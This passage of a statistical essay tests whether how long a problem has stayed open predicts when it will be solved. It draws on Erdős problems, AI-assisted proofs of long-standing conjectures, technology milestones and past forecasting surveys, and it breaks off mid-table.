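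A late count would still be useful if it included only solutions from before the original cut-off, because AI systems began solving open problems in large numbers only after that date. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to a model, and described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is 5.9% of the 4,000 (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). If the same share of Sempere's conjectures were solved, it would add 12 solutions to the five-year count. Those 12 plus the solutions expected from a constant rate of 0.59% would come to 18, close to the 17 that Laplace's rule predicts, but for reasons unrelated to the age of the problems.

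Sempere suggested a faster way to test the rule without this difficulty. Someone could take Wikipedia's list as it stood in 2015 and count how many of its problems mathematicians had solved by 2018 and by 2022. He decided against it because looking up each problem would take too long, and no one else seems to have done it.

AI Impacts' list and its 2020 update allow a small, unplanned version of the same test. Sempere noticed that the data showed no conjecture proved between 2014 and 2020, and thought this odd. If the list had about 84 open conjectures, the 0.59% rate would give only a 5% chance of no solutions in that period, and Laplace's rule would predict about eight if the conjectures were around 54 years old. Under either model, it is more likely that the update missed some solutions than that there were none.

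### Testing the effect of age

If the ten-year count is exactly 31, as Laplace's rule predicts, that would be evidence that the average solution rate on the list was about 1.6% a year, but not that young problems had been solved faster than old ones. A constant rate of 1.64% a year for every problem predicts 9.9 solutions in three years, 16.2 in five and 31.2 in ten, each within one of the rule's prediction.

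A low count would be just as ambiguous, because the rate could be independent of age or could fall with age from a lower starting level. Sempere's proposed correction has this weakness. If the three-year count didn't match the rule's prediction, he would add imaginary years of failure to every problem's record until the two matched, then check whether the adjusted rule predicted the later counts.

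If half of the 206 conjectures were 36 years old and the other half 100, Laplace's rule would predict 10.7, 17.1 and 31.2 solutions within three, five and ten years, nearly the same as for the real list. If only six were solved in the first three years, adding about 40 years of failure to each conjecture's record would make the rule fit that count. The adjusted rule would then predict 19 solutions in ten years, as would a constant rate fitted to the same six solutions. The adjusted rule could therefore pass its later checks perfectly even if there were no Lindy effect.

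To test the effect of age, the counts have to be separated by age. For the simplified list, the ten-year predictions are:

| Model | Solved, aged 36 at the start | Solved, aged 100 at the start | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 21.9 | 9.3 | 31.2 |
| Constant 1.64% a year | 15.6 | 15.6 | 31.2 |

Under Laplace's rule, about 70% of the solutions should come from the younger half, compared with 50% under any constant rate. The comparison doesn't require knowing the rate beforehand, because only the split matters. The list also suits this comparison because, like Hilbert's, it was fixed in advance.

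The small number of solutions again limits the test. An 80% chance of telling 70% from 50% requires about 50 solved problems. Laplace's rule predicts 11 in the first three years, which would give about a one in seven chance of detecting the difference, and 31 would give about an even chance. The real list has a wider spread of ages than the simplified one, which should help, and a model that uses each problem's exact age would use more of the information than a split into halves.

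A burst of solutions from AI would distort this test less than it would distort the total. If a new tool tripled the solution rate of every problem, the total would no longer be a useful test of the original forecast, but young and old problems would still benefit equally, and the extra solutions would make the split between them more precise. The test would mislead only if the tool helped more with problems of one age than of another.

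### Objections to the experiment

One reader made the familiar objection that the unit of time is arbitrary, since Sempere could just as well have used days, months or Martian years as trials. Sempere replied that the unit makes little difference for problems that have been open a while. A 20-year-old conjecture has a 4.5% chance of being solved in the next year if a trial lasts a year, and 4.8% if it lasts a month. The reader had offered to bet that switching to months would make the predicted times 12 times shorter, but withdrew the offer after realising that the conjectures' ages were already known.

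Sempere is right about this list. Making the trials arbitrarily short, as in the time-invariant rule of Sevilla and Erdil, would raise the expected three-year total for the simplified list only from 10.7 to 10.9. But it would raise the chance of a one-year-old conjecture being solved within three years from 60% to 75%, so the reply wouldn't apply to a list of newly posed problems.

Another reader pointed out that the outcomes are correlated, since better tools or more mathematicians would make many conjectures more likely to be solved. The experiment is therefore closer to a single observation of the yearly solution rate than to 206 separate ones. Sempere agreed, but still expected the result to be informative.

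This objection is more damaging, because the code draws each conjecture's outcome independently, which makes the published ranges too narrow. Suppose conditions over the three years are equally likely to halve every conjecture's chance or to raise it by half. The expected total stays at 10.7, but the 90% range widens from 6–16 to about 3–21. That range would include the average prediction of both constant rates, and a count of four would no longer be strong evidence against Laplace's rule. Splitting the conjectures by age largely avoids this problem too, as long as the shared conditions affect young and old problems alike.

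Readers also questioned whether the experiment was evidence about Laplace's rule in general. One noted that the rule would plainly fail for human life expectancy, so success with conjectures would be no reason to trust it elsewhere. Another argued that the rule is meant for cases without comparable past events, whereas here the rate at which other conjectures were solved is an obvious guide. Sempere agreed that this was a natural comparison but said that somebody would have to assemble the data. He also said he had come to like the rule a little less, because it may not account for the inner structure of what it is used to predict. In his original post, he had already proposed similar experiments on other subjects and with Davidson's framework.

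### Forecasting platforms

Sempere also wanted to see whether people could forecast better than Laplace's rule, by posting the conjectures on Manifold Markets, where users trade on the outcomes of questions, or on Metaculus, which combines its users' probability estimates. No such comparison appears to exist, nor does any published track record for a large set of dated conjectures.

In 2019, Lipton and Regan found mostly opinions about which way P versus NP would go, and little data on other problems. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch had polled researchers on P versus NP, and Ryan Williams had put the probability of P ≠ NP at 80%. These figures can't be scored against an elapsed-time prior because they give no date for a solution. A useful record would need the probability of a solution by a fixed year for many conjectures, including obscure ones that attract few forecasters.

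## Does the solution rate depend on a problem's age or on effort and tools?

A conjecture's age is a poor guide to how hard people have tried to solve it. A question that Paul Erdős asked in 1950 and everybody then forgot may have been open for 76 years and received a week's work, while a fashionable question from 2010 may have occupied dozens of people for a decade. Time on an open problem can be measured by the years since it was posed, by the calendar date (which determines what tools are available), or by the total effort spent on it so far.

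Elapsed-time priors use only the years since a problem was posed. A problem's age, the effort spent on it and the tools available usually increase together, so it is hard to tell which of them determines the solution rate. Since 2025, however, AI has greatly changed the effort and the tools, while every open problem has aged by little more than a year.

### If every 1% of extra effort counts the same

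Suppose that each 1% increase in the total effort spent on a problem has the same chance of solving it, provided it is still open. Let E(t) be the total effort by age t and E′(t) the effort per year. Total effort then grows by a fraction E′/E each year, and the solution rate is

h(t) = c·E′(t)/E(t),

where c fixes how much a given percentage is worth. With c = 0.5, 1% more effort brings a 0.5% chance of a solution. Accumulating this hazard makes the share of problems still open proportional to E^(−c), so doubling the total effort settles 1 − 2^(−0.5), or 29%, of the open problems, however much work came before.

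Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* defines trials as percentage increases in research and computation, partly because even the order of magnitude of the effort required is unknown.

If effort is steady, E is proportional to t, so E′/E = 1/t and

h(t) = c/t.

This is the narrow Lindy effect, and c = 1 gives the Lindy estimate. If yearly effort instead grows exponentially at a rate g from the day somebody poses the problem, total effort is proportional to e^(gt) − 1, and

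h(t) = cg/(1 − e^(−gt)).

For a young problem this is still close to c/t, but for an old one it approaches the constant cg. The table uses c = 0.5.

| Age | Steady effort: yearly rate | Effort growing 2% a year: yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| 50 years | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 100 years | 0.50% | 1.2% |
| 300 years | 0.17% | 1.0% |

The same law can therefore produce either a Lindy effect or a constant hazard, depending on how effort changes over time. The solution rate levels off only if effort grows exponentially. If yearly effort grew in proportion to a problem's age, the rate would still fall, as 2c/t.

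The solution rate depends heavily on which effort counts. If a new problem also benefits from all earlier mathematics, its total effort does not start at zero. If that earlier effort had always grown at 2% a year, E′/E would be 2% from the first day onward, and even a new problem would have a constant solution rate of 1% a year.

The percentage rule is only an assumption. If each year of one person's work instead has the same chance of success, regardless of how much work came before, the solution rate stays constant when effort is steady and rises exponentially when effort grows exponentially.

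### Why a mix of easy and hard problems could look exponential

Conjectures differ in difficulty, so the solution rate of a pool should fall as the easier ones are solved. Yet the data in both Wikipedia studies look roughly exponential, as they would if the rate were constant. Rising effort could explain this.

In the gamma pool used earlier, each problem had a constant chance of being solved per year, and the pooled rate was a/(b+t). If each problem has a constant chance per unit of effort instead, total effort takes the place of t, and the yearly rate becomes

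h(t) = a·E′(t)/(b + E(t)).

When E is much larger than b, this is the percentage rule with c = a. Differences in difficulty between problems are therefore enough to produce the rule, even if each problem's chance of being solved per unit of effort never changes.

Let a = 0.5 and b = 50, with effort measured in units of the first year's effort. If effort is steady, the pooled rate falls from 1% a year at the start to 0.33% at age 100 and 0.14% at age 300. If the effort on every problem grows by 2% a year, b + E equals 50e^(0.02t), which grows exactly as fast as yearly effort, so the pooled rate stays at 1%. The survival curve is then exactly exponential, even though the problems in the pool differ widely in difficulty. With a different b, the rate would start above or below 1% and approach it over about a century.

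Hisano and Sornette's figures give mixed evidence on whether effort per problem grew. The number of conjectures on their list grew about as fast as their proxy for the number of mathematicians, which suggests that effort per problem stayed roughly constant. But the number of solutions grew faster, as one would expect if effort per problem was rising or tools were improving.

Biased lists could also hide the fall in the solution rate, since people forget old unsolved problems. Forgetting would have to be severe to do this alone. With steady effort, a batch posed a century ago from the same pool would have a true rate of 1% in the first year and 0.33% at age 100. If two in three of the problems still open were missing from the list, the apparent rates would be 1.6% and 1%, which is still a fall. About five in six would have to be missing to make the two apparent rates equal. Forgetting on that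 scale is hard to believe for famous conjectures but not for obscure ones. Less forgetting would be needed if there were also delayed entry, which hides early solutions.

A list fixed in advance would help separate these explanations, because nobody can forget a problem already on it. If the rate fell with age on such a list but not on Wikipedia's, biased memory would be the more likely cause of the exponential pattern. If growing effort explains the pattern instead, the rate should fall once effort stops growing. In the example, it would drop from 1% to 0.5% over the next 50 years, as though the pool were new, whereas in a pool of equally hard problems it would stay level.

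Either comparison needs a measure of effort, such as the number of papers on each problem per year. But more mathematicians work on a problem when a solution looks close, which would make effort seem more productive than it is. The arrival of AI is a change in tools that is easier to date.

### Erdős's problems before and after AI

Bloom started his site in 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved or forgotten. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reported that 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved" from January 2024 to August 2025, or 5.6 a month. AI systems began contributing in October 2025, and Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported in February 2026 that they had helped to move about 100 more, or about 25 a month. In August 2026 the site had 565 solved problems and 652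 open ones.

Up to February, AI helped mainly by searching the literature, so most of this jump was not new mathematics. Mehtaab Sawhney, then at Columbia University, thought problem 339 was too straightforward to be open, and ChatGPT found him a reference to a solution. He and Mark Sellke then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine other problems and partial solutions to 11 more. A remark deep in a 1981 paper turned out to have inadvertently settled problem 1089. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he believed was the first fully autonomous AI solution of an open Erdős problem, number 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had resolved it in a 1977 paper.

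Problem 333 was thus counted as open for 48 years after it had been solved. Dating such cases to the year of rediscovery inflates the number of solutions after AI arrived and makes the earlier solution rate look too low, so they should be dated to the year of the original solution. The 111 earlier status changes need the same correction, since some of them also came from finding or verifying an old proof.

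The site had also changed how much effort went into the problems. Even if 700 problems had been open throughout, 111 status changes in 20 months would be nearly 10% a year, about ten times the rate in the Wikipedia studies. Rediscoveries explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. In August 2025, two months before the first AI contributions, Bloom added a comment section, where amateurs and professionals began to work together. That November Wouter van Doorn, who worked for a customer-service company, posted progress he had made without AI on problem 1102, which Erdős had posed about 44 years earlier, in 1981, and discussed the argument there with Terence Tao. Some of the later increase might have happened without AI.

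New AI proofs followed quickly, though. By 4 January 2026, Barreto and his friend Liam Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. By February, Scientific American had counted at least two original proofs made with little human input. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem from 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI announced solutions to three more of Erdős's problems on 1 August.

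Nobody appears to have published the ages of all the problems in these counts, or a monthly total that excludes the rediscoveries. The August figure of 565 can't replace that total because it includes every problem ever solved.

Human effort also changed. Noga Alon of Princeton, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta that he had stopped trying because "there is no point anymore". If many others stop too, the number of mathematicians will become a poor measure of the effort spent on these problems.

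### The same problems with different tools

Calculating a solution rate from announcements of individual solutions also requires the number of problems attempted. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Tao described AI's record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". A few tests do report how many problems they covered.

| Test | Problems tried | Newly settled | Share |
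|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 Erdős problems | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 formal statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| Epoch AI, list of August 2026 | 68 hard Erdős conjectures | 2 within budget, 5 in all | 3% or 7% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 problems | 234 | 5.9% |

The January team also found that nine of its 700 problems had already been solved, so problems wrongly listed as open outnumbered new solutions by two to one. *FrontierMath Erdős* notes that the nine statements in the May figure came from only seven problems, two of which remain open, so that figure is somewhat high. The last row counts the full solutions in the release announced in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

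The share of problems solved rose about tenfold in nine months. The lists and budgets differ too much for an exact comparison, but the problems being nine months older could not plausibly explain the increase.

*FrontierMath Erdős* gives a cleaner comparison because it tested five AI models on the same conjectures, which Bloom chose for interest and difficulty. Each model had to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, without human help, for at most $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, numbers 74 and 126, and the other four settled none.

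The researchers also repeated the attempts with Astra, which gives stronger evidence than two successes against zero. Astra settled number 74 in all six attempts and number 126 in all four, each time for less than $300. The four other models tried each conjecture once, and all eight attempts failed. If the models had been equally able, the chance of all ten successes going to Astra would have been about one in 44,000. The conjectures were the same age for every model, so only the tools can explain the difference.

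Repeated attempts also give more than one waiting time per problem, which human mathematics does not, and so help show how much problems differ in difficulty. Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts (7%) at the conjectures it tried repeatedly. It succeeded in all six attempts at one of them, which would have had a one-in-seven-million chance if all the conjectures were equally hard. It failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 others. Open problems of similar prestige evidently differ greatly in difficulty, at least for one AI model.

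The returns on extra spending fell, as expected with such a mix. Astra's first pass through the list settled three conjectures, including number 1, whose disproof cost $405 and so exceeded the limit. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, raised the total cost from roughly $20,000 to more than $220,000 but settled only two more. If all the conjectures were equally hard and each dollar had the same chance of settling one, the extra spending would have settled far more.

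But it isn't a proper test of the percentage rule. Each attempt started afresh, whereas human mathematicians build on earlier partial results. The attempts also weren't fully independent. Bloom's first impression was that the six disproofs of number 74 contained three distinct arguments and that the two disproofs of number 1 were essentially the same. The problems Astra finds easy may be ones that suit its training, so a different system or a human could find other problems easy.

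### Did old problems gain as much as young ones?

Under the effort law, adding the same amount of work to every problem most helps those that have received the least. Suppose that AI adds the equivalent of ten years of one mathematician's work to every problem. With c = 0.5, a problem that has already received ten years of work gets a 29% chance of being solved, because its total effort doubles, while one that has received 1,000 years gets a 0.5% chance. A tool that multiplies everybody's productivity would instead raise both problems' chances by the same factor. Neither effect depends directly on a problem's age, since an old problem may have received hardly any work.

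The first wave of solutions seemed to fit the effort law. Bloom writes in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems solved by AI were obscure and forgotten until his website popularised them, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of known techniques. Such problems had received little effort before, so a small amount of new effort was a large percentage increase. In February 2026 Scientific American wrote that AI was still nowhere near solving major open problems.

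The problems solved later included some that generations of mathematicians had worked on. The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous, but *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) describes two other results from the same week in November. Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, and OpenAI announced an answer to a question from the late 1960s about how fast a computer can in principle multiply two large grids of numbers. AI also proved the local smoothing conjecture in October, which concerns how concentrated waves can become, and the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in November, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups.

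| Problem | Posed | Settled with AI | Approximate age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November 2026 | 167 years |
| Erdős problem 1 | 1931 | 2026 | 95 years |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | July 2026 | 87 years |
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | May 2026 | 80 years |
| Speed of matrix multiplication | late 1960s | November 2026 | 57 years |
| VP ≠ VNP | late 1970s | November 2026 | 48 years |
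| Convergence of Nesterov's method | 1983 | October 2025 | 42 years |
| Local smoothing conjecture | 1991 | October 2026 | 35 years |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | 2009 | November 2026 | 17 years |

The new tools clearly helped solve some very old problems. Number 1 is probably the oldest Erdős problem that was still open, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". But these ages cannot show that old problems gained as much as young ones, since solutions to old problems attract more notice. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* found that old problems were fully resolved about as often as the rest in its records of AI-assisted papers, but those records have a related bias because failed attempts rarely become papers.

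The cases do show that a lot can change while a problem's age barely increases. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. But the attempt raised the proven minimum share of those zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. That month, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* described the remaining Millennium Prize Problems as still far out of reach.

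In October, OpenAI's release included a proof that no zeros lie beyond a certain distance from the critical line. Leech and colleagues note that this result excluded a quarter of the strip where zeros could be, whereas mathematicians had previously excluded only a sliver. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge posted the full proof, which he had found with Claude. The problem was about 167 years old at the time of both results.

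Rival solutions also arrived close together. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI announced a solution of the Navier-Stokes problem 12 hours after Tristan Buckmaster announced his work with Alpöge, and OpenAI's proof of VP ≠ VNP appeared within hours of Anthropic's. If two groups each had an independent, steady 1% chance per year of finding a solution, either coincidence would be extremely unlikely. Companies may have hurried to publish after a competitor did, but both must still have reached a solution at nearly the same time, after decades without one.

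### Why a jump at one date rules out a fixed curve in age

If the solution rate depends only on age, the expected number of solutions in a year on a fixed list of problems is the sum of the problems' rates at their current ages. As the problems age by a year, a constant hazard leaves the rate of each open problem unchanged. The time-invariant version of Laplace's rule lowers the rate of a 50-year-old problem by 2%, from 1/50 to 1/51. Neither model allows the rates of problems aged 17, 80 and 167 to jump in the same year. Another curve could rise sharply at one age, but problems of different ages would reach that age in different years.

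OpenAI's October release contained 234 full solutions to its 4,000 problems, while mathematicians settling a constant 1% a year would solve about 40. Under the percentage rule with c = 0.5, settling that share of a list (5.9%) requires 13% more total effort, which would take six years if the total grew by 2% a year. According to Leech and colleagues, the model used an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000. So either that computing was equivalent to a great deal of human work, or the new tools raised the chance of success per unit of effort.

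Age may still matter even if the solution rate jumps, because the rate could be the product of a factor for the date and a function of age, h = m(date)·h₀(age). If AI multiplied every problem's rate by ten, forecasts of the rate based on age alone would be far too low, but the ratio between the rates of young and old problems would stay the same, and so would any Lindy pattern. Testing for the Lindy effect therefore requires comparing problems of different ages on the same date, with the same tools.

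The choice of targets makes this harder, because if solvers pick old problems that are famous or young ones that are easy, the ages of the solved problems will reflect those choices. The DeepMind team tried 353 statements in May because volunteers had already written those in formal logic. Erdős problems come mostly from number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, fields that AI handles relatively well. OpenAI's October model produced results on 9% of the problems it tried, counting partial solutions, whereas Leech and colleagues put the rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement at 45%.

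The 4,000 problems in OpenAI's test could support a much better comparison by age than any of the lists of human solutions, if somebody published the year each problem was posed, including the ones that weren't solved. With 234 solutions, a researcher could split the list at its median age and have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the younger half supplied 59% of the solutions instead of 50%. Laplace's rule implied a share of about 70% for the younger half of Sempere's simplified list, so a gap of that size would be easy to detect. The researcher would first have to remove problems already solved in the literature and correct the count for errors. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

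## What do engineering goals and technology milestones show?

The best data on engineering goals come from five lists that Japanese experts published between 1971 and 1992. They suggest that the longer a goal has been open, the less likely it is to be met in the next year. About 70% of the 4,320 topics had come true at least partly within 17 or 18 years, but that share had barely changed by 2009, when the oldest list was 38 years old. Other collections are small, contain only successes or give results for a single date.

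Elapsed-time priors are harder to test on engineering goals than on conjectures, because it is often unclear when work on a goal began or succeeded. A goal can also become pointless when a better technology appears.

### When does the wait begin and end?

Contact lenses show how much the choice of dates matters. Sempere's *Some examples of technology timelines* gives several possible starting points. Leonardo da Vinci described a related idea in 1508, and Thomas Young experimented with wax lenses in 1801. In 1888 a German ophthalmologist made glass lenses and tried them on rabbits, himself and a few volunteers, but nobody could wear them for more than a couple of hours. Smaller lenses that people could wear for up to 16 hours a day arrived in 1949.

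The last column of the table shows what the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule would have predicted in 1900.

| Start of the wait | Wait for a glass lens (1888) | Wait for an all-day lens (1949) | Predicted chance of an all-day lens by 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1508, first idea | 380 years | 441 years | 11% |
| 1801, first experiments | 87 years | 148 years | 34% |
| 1888, first glass lens | none | 61 years | 81% |

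The chance a Lindy forecast gives varies sevenfold across the three rows depending on the start date, whereas a forecaster with a known constant rate would give the same chance in all of them.

Crawford (2022), in *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, argues that nobody will produce an invention until it is technically possible and has a market. On this view, the wait should be measured from when both conditions hold. Counting from the first idea adds years in which success was impossible, so the solution rate would seem to rise with age even if it was constant once serious work could begin.

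Hindsight can cause the opposite error. People naturally date a success from the work that led to it, but an unfulfilled ambition from the first person who had it. The atomic bomb took seven years from the first fission reaction in 1938, while the wait for the flying car has lasted a century if it is counted from the prototypes of 1926. If a researcher dates successes and failures this way, the successes will have shorter waits than the failures, which looks like a Lindy effect.

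The end of the wait can be just as unclear. Sempere classes flying cars as not yet achieved, though companies sell them for $100,000 to anyone with a pilot's licence. If a working prototype counts as success, engineers achieved the goal in 1926.

Studies of the lag between an invention and its market cover the time after a goal has been achieved. The first handheld phone dates from 1973, but customers couldn't buy one until 1983. The roboticist Rodney Brooks treats the move from a well-engineered product to mass adoption as a separate stage, and estimates that it typically takes 20 years or more even for software. These lags can't show how likely an unachieved goal is to be achieved, because the data leave out goals that never led to an invention.

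### Davidson's 11 technologies

Davidson looked for evidence on how long scientific fields take to achieve ambitious goals and reported 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years and a mean of 78. *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to his report, lists the examples in ten entries, one of which gives two end dates for research on DNA. Counting both dates as separate examples, and ending the nuclear entry with the bomb instead of the first power plant, reproduces his median and mean.

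| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery of the electron, 1895 | Standard model of particle physics, 1970 | 75 |
| Before the discovery of the strong nuclear force, 1930 | Atomic bomb, 1945 | 15 |
| Lavoisier's definition of an element, 1789 | Mendeleev's periodic table, 1871 | 82 |
| DNA's components unknown, 1927 | How DNA, RNA and proteins are related, 1957 | 30 |
| DNA's components unknown, 1927 | Rapid sequencing and gene editing, 2020 | 93 |
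| Folk remedies for infections, 1900 | Most of today's classes of antibiotics, 1962 | 62 |
| Before powered flight, 1900 | Moon landing and jumbo jet, 1969 | 69 |
| General-purpose digital computer, 1945 | 3 billion internet users, 2015 | 70 |
| First solar panel, 1881 | 2.6% of the world's electricity, 2017 | 136 |
| Start of electrification in the US and Britain, 1880 | End of the process, 1960 | 80 |
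| Commercial steam engine, 1712 | 80% of US power, 1860 | 148 |

Few of these were goals anybody set at the start date. Lavoisier was not trying to produce Mendeleev's table, and the builders of the first digital computer were not aiming for 3 billion internet users. Several intervals also begin with a working invention and end with its widespread use, so they are closer to Brooks's adoption stage than to the time needed to invent something. The 75-year median depends heavily on these choices of start and end points. For instance, ending the solar entry when panels supplied 1% of the world's electricity would have shortened that interval.

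Even with perfect dates, the list could not give a solution rate, because it omits the years people spent on goals they never achieved. Eleven successes in a combined 860 years come to 1.3% a year, but that would be the solution rate only if every such effort succeeded. A Weibull curve fitted to the 11 intervals has a shape parameter of about 2.2, which implies a steeply rising rate, but lists that include only successes usually show this distortion.

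Davidson acknowledges the selection bias and says that he would ideally have used data on how often ambitious fields succeed. He used the examples instead to suggest a first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of effort. Taken at face value, he thought, they suggest between 1/100 and 1/50. His conservative estimate is 1/300, and selection bias accounts for a threefold reduction. (His other reasons include the possibility that AGI is more ambitious than anything on the list.)

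The threefold reduction is equivalent to assuming that for every success there were two unachieved goals that people had worked on for equally long. There would then be 11 successes in 2,580 years of effort instead of 860, and the rate would drop from 1.3% to 0.4%. Davidson does not derive the factor from a count of failures, though, and it could easily be too small or too large.

He suggests the bias is limited because researchers would not sustain a serious effort for long if a goal were hopeless, so a field that has lasted is more like the successful ones. That is plausible up to a point, but some fields pursue a goal for decades without reaching it. His reviewers suggested other comparison groups, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, turning lead into gold cheaply, and flying to the Moon. A list of that kind would contain many more failures, although people did reach the Moon.

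### Counting the failures

Sempere's timelines include one set of efforts that counts failures as well as successes. Of 34 countries that tried to obtain nuclear weapons, nine succeeded, taking 14 years on average. The unsuccessful programmes ended after an average of 20 years, excluding six countries whose history is uncertain.

The nine successes took a combined 126 years, which would give a rate of 7.1% a year. Adding the 380 years that the 19 other countries spent lowers the rate to 1.8%. Leaving out the failures would make the rate look four times too high.

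These averages also give a crude test of whether the success rate falls over time. If countries had a constant chance of succeeding each year and a constant chance of giving up, successes and abandonments would come after the same number of years on average. Successes came six years earlier on average, as they would if a programme's chance of success fell with time. But the same gap would appear if governments became more likely to give up over time. It could also be due to chance, since its standard error is about five years.

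A more serious problem is that countries differed greatly in how hard they tried. Sempere contrasts Israel and North Korea with Switzerland, whose programme produced committees and reports but no weapon. Countries may also have stopped because their programmes were going badly. In that case the data leave out the further years they would have spent without success, and 1.8% is too high for a country that never gives up.

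Prizes avoid some of these difficulties because the sponsor announces a start date and defines success in advance. In 1959 the industrialist Henry Kremer offered a prize for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a figure of eight around two markers half a mile apart. The *Gossamer Condor* won it in 1977, after 18 years. Human-powered flight took nearly 500 years if the count starts with Leonardo's sketches of flying machines in the 1480s.

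A prize that lapses is also informative, since its sponsor's deadline gives a clear censoring date. The Google Lunar X Prize, for a privately funded robotic landing on the Moon, opened in 2007 and ended in 2018 without a winner. Estimating a success rate would require data on every prize offered, including obscure ones that lapsed and left few records. Even then, incentives can change while a prize is open. Kremer's prize grew from £5,000 to £50,000 before anybody won it, so a higher success rate among prizes that have been open longer might only reflect the extra money.

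Vaccines are another natural set of goals, with the wait measured from the identification of a disease's cause to the first vaccine. Measles took nine years, from 1954 to 1963. Malaria took 141, from the discovery of the parasite in 1880 to the first malaria vaccine the World Health Organization recommended, in 2021. HIV was identified in 1983, and its wait would be censored at its present length until there is a vaccine.

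Three diseases are too few to show how the rate changes, and even a complete list would mix diseases whose waits began with different tools available. Work on malaria started when almost none of the modern tools existed, while work on measles started just after researchers had learned to grow the virus in the laboratory. As with conjectures, a researcher would have to compare diseases whose waits began in the same period.

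### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Because they fixed the list in advance, its failures can be counted as well as its successes. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to score it. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), each expert rated every innovation on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had come true to one that made no sense. An innovation counted as achieved if its average rating fell in the top two categories.

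About 45 of the 100 passed. Business computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes were among the best rated, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list, so Muehlhauser considers them hugely overconfident.

The judges disagreed considerably about how many innovations had occurred. They agreed most on concrete items such as satellite broadcasts and least on vague ones such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Some goals had also lost their appeal by then. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, noted that automated grocery stores were technically feasible but that people did not want them.

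A single scoring gives only one point on the survival curve, so it can't distinguish a constant rate from a Lindy curve. At a constant rate of 1.8% a year, 45% of the goals would have come true in the 33 years to 2000. The same share would have come true in a mix of easy and hard goals whose yearly rates follow a gamma distribution, if the median remaining wait is the goal's age plus 40 years.

Scoring the remaining 55 innovations again would help to distinguish the constant rate from the Lindy pool. The constant rate predicts that another 21 should have come true by 2026, and the Lindy pool predicts 14. With only 55 innovations, a test would detect that difference less than half the time. As with Hilbert's problems, all the entries are also the same age, so the test could not separate the effect of age from that of the calendar period.

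Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, equivalent to a constant rate of 4.9% a year, compared with 1.8% for the whole list. The goals therefore differed greatly in difficulty, or at least in how fast their fields were advancing. Such a mix would make the overall rate fall even if each field's rate stayed constant. In 1967, an observer who knew the fields could have predicted some of that fall without considering how long the goals had been open.

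An older collection of predictions covers longer waits. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened later, and found that less than half had come true or were coming true. At a constant 1.8% a year, a prediction made in 1915 would have had a 67% chance of coming true by 1976, and even one made in 1940 would have had a 48% chance. We would expect this shortfall if the rate falls with age.

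It is weak evidence, however, because Wise's collection, unlike Kahn and Wiener's, includes predictions that things would stay the same. It also includes predictions about the effects of technology, which were less accurate than those about the technology itself. People in 1915 may have predicted harder things.

Fye (2013) found that technology forecasts overestimate the time to an event as often as they underestimate it. As with Gott's rule, such an even split is not evidence of whether the rate falls over time.

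### Japan's five lists

Japan has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions at least twice and see a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes how expert panels reviewed the topics from the first five surveys as part of the ninth, in 2009, and classified each as fully realized, partly realized or not realized.

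About 70% of the topics were at least partly realized. According to Yokoo, the fully realized share grows with time, but the other 30% remain unrealized. She infers that they are impossible to realize within a few decades or have become obsolete.

This clear claim that the rate falls can be checked against earlier assessments of the same lists. *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (未来工学研究所, 2011), a study by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering, gives results for each list at nearly the same age. It describes the assessments as made after 20 years, but they were made 17 or 18 years after the lists appeared.

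| List | Topics | Assessed in | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
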